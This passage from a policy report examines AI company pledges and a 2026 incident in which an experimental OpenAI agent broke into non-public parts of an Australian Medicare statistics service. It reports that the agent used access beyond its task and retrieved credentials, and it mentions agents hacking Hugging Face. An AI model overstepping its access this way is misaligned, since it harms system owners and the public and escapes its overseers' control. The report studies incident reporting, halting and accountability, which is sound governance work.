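Only INPO comes close to meeting all four conditions, and a planner should be careful about drawing a rule from a single success. But the failures also fit the pattern, and simple arithmetic shows why the conditions work together. A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is more than breaking it would save.

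The safeguard in the earlier example left a company $15 million a year worse off. If outsiders were certain to notice that the company had dropped it, a penalty of just over $15 million would be enough to deter the company. If they would notice half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million. If they noticed as rarely as journalists noticed the missed climate targets, 3 times in 88, it would have to exceed $440 million. Paying for a good checker is usually easier than finding a penalty that large.

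Whoever checks a company should not depend on its goodwill. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for copying a US system of car safety ratings, in which insurers fund the institute that rates the cars. Insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for the crashes.

Governments must keep the threat of regulation in place after companies make a voluntary pledge. The Deepwater Horizon commission recounts that the federal environmental regulator held off regulating coal ash, the toxic waste from power stations, because American electricity companies were following a voluntary plan of their own. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, therefore wanted any oil-industry counterpart to INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, to add to strong federal regulation, according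 to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A government that accepts a pledge should publish the rule it will adopt if companies break it, and the date on which it will decide.

Suppose an AI company offers to "delay training whenever our security is inadequate". A planner could ask it to promise this instead:

- **Promise:** it will not start pretraining its next model until its security meets a named, published standard.
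- **Checker:** an assessor chosen by a government institute will publish its verdict before training starts.
- **Cost of leaving:** the company will deposit $50 million with a third party and lose it if it starts without approval or withdraws from the arrangement.
- **Law:** if any of the leading developers has not signed within six months, the government will introduce a bill that makes the standard compulsory.

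The deposit would deter a company from breaking a promise to gain $15 million, even if the company had only a one-in-three chance of getting caught. It would not deter a leading developer that expected a six-week head start to bring in billions. When breaking a promise is that profitable, the plan needs a regulator with the power to stop the training run, and it should rely on the pledge only until that regulator exists.

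## Worked example: an AI incident that crosses borders

Australia had no regulator with that power in June 2026, when an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach did little damage, but it shows why incidents that cross borders are hard to handle. OpenAI and Medicare answered to different governments, and no rule settled who should tell whom about a breach.

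### Ninety-two days

OpenAI was testing and training an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it got into non-public parts of a statistics service at Services Australia, the federal agency that administers Medicare. This is OpenAI's account, as quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The company also says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

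In November a minister gave parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has a timeline based on them that divides the delay into three parts.

| Period | Who knew | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Nobody, though OpenAI had the records | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI | 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | OpenAI and, from the second day, Services Australia | 9 |

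After its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI searched billions of old test and training runs and found the breach. It had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have known slightly earlier. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check, began testing the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

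The first notice also seems to have been wrong on one point. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems), but by the end of September, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A duty to notify should therefore include a duty to correct the notice.

Most reform proposals focus on a reporting deadline. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have cut OpenAI's reporting delay from 29 days to one, and the total delay from 92 days to 64. Such a rule is worth having, but more than half of the total delay came before OpenAI noticed anything.

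### Who had a duty to tell whom

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell Australia. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious losses of personal information, but the duty falls on the organisation that held the data, and the agent apparently took no personal information. California's SB 53 probably did not cover the breach either, because nobody was hurt. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach to California, the state would have had no duty to tell the Australian government. Reports required by the EU AI Act go to European authorities.

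It wasn't obvious whom to tell, either. OpenAI's models had also gathered data, some of it public, from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, the health department of Victoria and a federal health research institute. To report everything promptly, a company would have needed contacts in three governments.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government's arrangements, which officials had designed and tested for attacks by malicious hackers. Staff were unsure whether an attack that no human had intended was something new, so nobody considered its wider implications early.

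### What Australia changed

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that can fine AI companies, and a law that would require them to report incidents to the government quickly, accept independent testing and publish their safety frameworks. Parliament should receive the bill in 2027. So far, little has changed in law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation on reporting is only to "consider" a mandatory scheme, and that it sets no start date.

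Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). By November it was clear that the company would face no criminal penalty. When a reporter asked whether the breach would have violated the planned law, Albanese did not answer directly (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*).

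Prosecutors would find this case difficult because hacking laws are written for break-ins that a human intended, as Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) explains about American law. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) also finds no clear way to hold a developer liable under existing American rules. Australia's review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that anyone meant the model to break in.

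"Reasonable steps" is vague, but courts could judge developers against the ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. These include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, building a way to shut it down quickly, and notifying the people affected and the government. A developer that had ignored most of them would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

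Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants executives to be criminally liable because AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". At least for late reporting, as for broken pledges, the chance of getting caught matters more than the company's wealth. Suppose that telling a foreign government about a breach costs a developer $20 million in inquiries and lost contracts, and that a company caught hiding one pays this as well as the fine. If outsiders would discover one concealed breach in ten, the fine must exceed $180 million to deter concealment. OpenAI takes in that much in a day and a third. If outsiders would discover only one in a hundred, the fine must exceed $1.98 billion. Services Australia seems not to have noticed the June breach by itself, so the chance of discovery may be closer to one in a hundred.

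### Seven tasks for the next incident

Suppose the next breach is worse, and an American company's AI agent breaks into the system that pays Medicare claims, stopping payments to doctors and hospitals for a week. The table shows who would be responsible for each of the seven tasks that follow the breach.

A full circle (●) means a law in force in December 2026 fills the cell. A half circle (◐) means that such a law fills only part of the cell, or that the cell rests on a contract, a government policy or voluntary guidance. An empty circle (○) means none of these exists, so the entry is a suggestion.

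| Task | Named actor | Authority | Money | Incentive | Backstop | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developer ◐ | Controls the model and its records ● | Developer's budget, with a required minimum ○ | Fine for missing what it should have seen ○ | Services Australia, watching its own systems ◐ | A tester plays a straying agent; count the hours to an alarm ◐ |
| Notify | Developer, to the national cyber centre within 24 hours ○ | The law planned for 2027 ○ | Developer pays a duty officer; Australia staffs a line day and night ◐ | Fine for lateness, leniency for promptness ○ | Cloud provider, then the US government ○ | Send a mock notice at 2.42 a.m.; time it to the minister ◐ |
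| Judge severity | National Cyber Security Coordinator, with the AI Safety Institute ◐ | Existing role of bringing agencies together ◐ | Existing budgets ◐ | Published time taken for each rating ○ | Severe by default after 24 hours ○ | Two teams rate the same case separately ○ |
| Order a halt | US Secretary of Commerce, if the developer won't stop ○ | The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it ○ | Developer bears the lost work ○ | Must answer Australia's request in writing that day ○ | Cloud provider cuts off the servers ◐ | Stop a test run without warning ◐ |
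| Contain | Services Australia ● | Runs the network ● | Annual budget ● | Its minister answers to parliament ◐ | Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency ● | Take the system offline for an hour ◐ |
| Restore services | Services Australia ● | Runs the payments ● | Annual budget, which the developer later repays ◐ | Published limit on days offline ○ | Advance payments to clinics and city hospitals ○ | Rebuild from backups against the clock ◐ |
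| Compensate | Developer ◐ | Liability without proof of fault ○ | Compulsory insurance ○ | Lower premium for good drill results ○ | A pool that all frontier developers fund ○ | Insurers settle an invented claim ○ |

On this rough count, the law fills 7 of the 42 cells, partly fills 15 and leaves 20 empty. Six of the seven concern containing the breach and restoring services, which Services Australia can do without anyone's permission. The rows with the most empty cells are those where Australia needs something from an American company or official. No cell in the incentive column is completely filled.

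**Detecting.** Fining companies for discovering breaches late could discourage them from searching old records, which is how OpenAI found the June breach. The law should require regular searches and reserve the heaviest fines for breaches that someone else discovers. The review suggests protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, much as Australia already limits how officials can use some of the information that hacking victims give them.

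**Judging severity.** OpenAI knew what its agent had done and Services Australia knew what was on the server, but neither could rate the incident alone, and they had no common scale. The American practices recommend that each developer set up its own severity scores, but leave incident severity scores for future work. Treating unrated incidents as severe will produce false alarms, but these do less harm than another nine days in which the coordinator hears nothing.

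**Ordering a halt.** The agent got into the portal between about 4 and 5 in the morning. No minister could have intervened that quickly, so the developer has to be responsible for stopping an agent while it is acting, with automatic controls and an engineer on duty. A government order is useful in the following days, if the developer wants to keep running the same model. Australia can't give that order to a company in California, and for now neither can any American official. Australia can threaten to close its market, but a market of about 28 million people may not be worth much to the company.

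The cloud provider whose servers run the model could cut the model off within minutes. Contracts usually let a provider suspend a customer that attacks others. But the developer may be one of the provider's largest customers, and the provider may not be able to see what the model is doing. The contract should therefore name an official whose request the provider must obey, and protect the provider from claims for damages if the request is mistaken.

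**Restoring services.** Clinics would still have to pay their staff while Australia's Medicare was offline. After criminals disabled Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, in February 2024, the US Medicare programme advanced more than $3 billion to hospitals and doctors. Australia could do the same by paying each clinic its average weekly claims and correcting the sum later. City hospitals should also keep enough paper forms to record treatment during an outage.

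**Compensating.** Australian clinics could sue the developer, but they would have to prove fault and then enforce the judgment in the United States. No law requires the developer to insure against such claims, and insurers may exclude them. A small clinic is unlikely to spend years in court to recover the cost of a week's overdraft. A fixed payment from an insurer licensed in Australia for each day of lost service would suit it better.

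The table has no row for a regional body because Australia does not belong to one with power over AI companies. If the victim were in France, the EU's AI Office could receive the report and restrict the model on the European market. The nearest equivalent in the Pacific is PaCSON, a network of government cyber security teams. It could warn Australia's neighbours, which may run similar software, but could not give orders.

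### Plans filed in advance

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to settle many of these matters before an incident. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios written by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for the scenarios that concern them. A plan would state what triggers action, what the filer will then do and what resources it has set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and overlaps.

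For the Medicare case, OpenAI might have filed: "If one of our agents enters a foreign government's system without permission, we will telephone that government within 24 hours." Services Australia might have filed: "If a developer reports a breach, our duty officer will tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator within two hours." Someone comparing the two would have noticed that neither gave the number OpenAI was supposed to call.

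The registry handles task and actor well. It also handles incentives well, which most plans leave out. A filer with a strong plan could get lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts, and one that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond. These incentives matter because, as Mengesha argues, the costs of preparing fall on a few companies while the benefits spread across society. The registry is weaker on authority and money. A company that prefers to keep its options open has no reason to file unless a law or a large customer requires it to, though Mengesha thinks transparency without a legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination a great deal. The public authority would presumably depend on taxes.

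A company might also file a plan for show. The bond is meant to prevent this, but if the company writes its own trigger, it can choose one it never expects to meet. If OpenAI had promised to notify governments whenever an agent reached patients' records, the Medicare breach would not have required it to notify them. The panel should set a minimum trigger for each scenario, and companies could add stricter ones.

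Secrecy is harder to resolve. Mengesha would let many people see the scenarios but restrict the plans to the authority and the actors concerned, since a detailed plan could help an attacker. Outsiders couldn't then judge whether a plan was any good, just as they can't judge Britain's unpublished triggers for pandemic response. The body that runs a statistics website might not count as an actor concerned, so it might never see the plan meant to protect it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish who calls whom and by when, but keep the technical steps private.

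Slowness is the least serious objection to the registry, as long as nobody expects it to work during an incident. A panel that updates its scenarios once a year will miss some new dangers, but a telephone number and a deadline would have helped in September no matter what the agent had done.

### Roles that follow control

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes a broader approach, arguing that responsibilities should reflect what each actor actually controls among models, interfaces, permissions and applications, what information it can access, and how well it can respond. Its contributors include Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, as well as researchers from Cambridge and Munich.

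This principle gives sensible answers for several rows of the table. OpenAI should detect and stop a straying agent because it controlled the model, and Services Australia should contain the breach because it controlled the portal. But the principle is little help in deciding who compensates the victims, because the actor with the most control may not have enough money. Control also doesn't give an actor a reason to act. OpenAI had complete control over the information for 29 days and told no one in Australia. The principle settles the question about the actor and helps with the one about the task, but the other three questions, about authority, money and incentives, need separate provisions.

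The contributors also assessed how ready 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The contributors also found clear gaps in cross-border exercises. Public information may leave out confidential arrangements between allies, but Australia and the United States are close allies, and whatever arrangements they had did not get the news to Canberra in August.

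In November, scholars at Harvard Law School discussed how government should respond to attacks like the one on Hugging Face (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026). A planner needs a different answer for each task. A regulator that can halt a model in California cannot restart payments in Canberra, while an Australian agency that restores its own service in a day cannot stop the agent from doing the same thing elsewhere.

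### Test the plan before the incident

Having a plan is weak evidence of being ready. The Australian National Audit Office reported that 82 per cent of the federal bodies it covered had an incident response plan by their own assessment. But when it examined Services Australia and another agency in 2024, it found that neither was well placed to keep working or recover after a major breach, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

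Plans that work against criminals may also fail against a straying AI agent. The lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have rehearsed for ransomware and stolen data, but few have updated their plans for AI incidents. An ordinary exercise begins when staff find an intruder, whereas one for the Medicare case would have had to begin with an email from the company responsible.

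A drill of the notification line costs almost nothing. A developer sends a message, marked as an exercise, at an unannounced time, and both sides record when each person on the list receives it. Even a few successes prove little, because a line that works only 80 per cent of the time will pass three drills in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). It will pass twelve in a row only 7 per cent of the time (0.8¹² = 0.07), so monthly drills would probably reveal the problem within a year.

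Halting a model or shutting down a payment system is more expensive to rehearse, and a careless rehearsal could cause the failure it is supposed to prevent. Rehearsing once or twice a year, on a test run or a quiet night, is probably enough. Somebody from outside should set the scenario, because staff who write their own tend to choose one they can handle. The results should go to whoever controls the budget, because they show how many specialists are missing. The Australian Computer Society's chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked of the government's plans, "Where are those people in the plan?", meaning the specialists who would test models and investigate incidents.

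### A checklist for any assignment

An assignment is complete if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Could an outsider tell, on a given date, whether someone had done the task?
2. Does the plan name one post as lead, with a deputy, and can others reach it tonight?
3. Does a law or contract in force let the lead act, including against a company or agency in another country?
4. Will the money last as long as the duty, even if the largest payer leaves?
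5. Does the lead lose more by neglecting the task than by doing it, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices?
6. Will a backstop with separate money take over at a point that outsiders can observe?
7. Where one actor hands work to another, do both know the recipient and the deadline?
8. Has someone from outside tested the arrangement in the past year, and has a named person fixed what failed?
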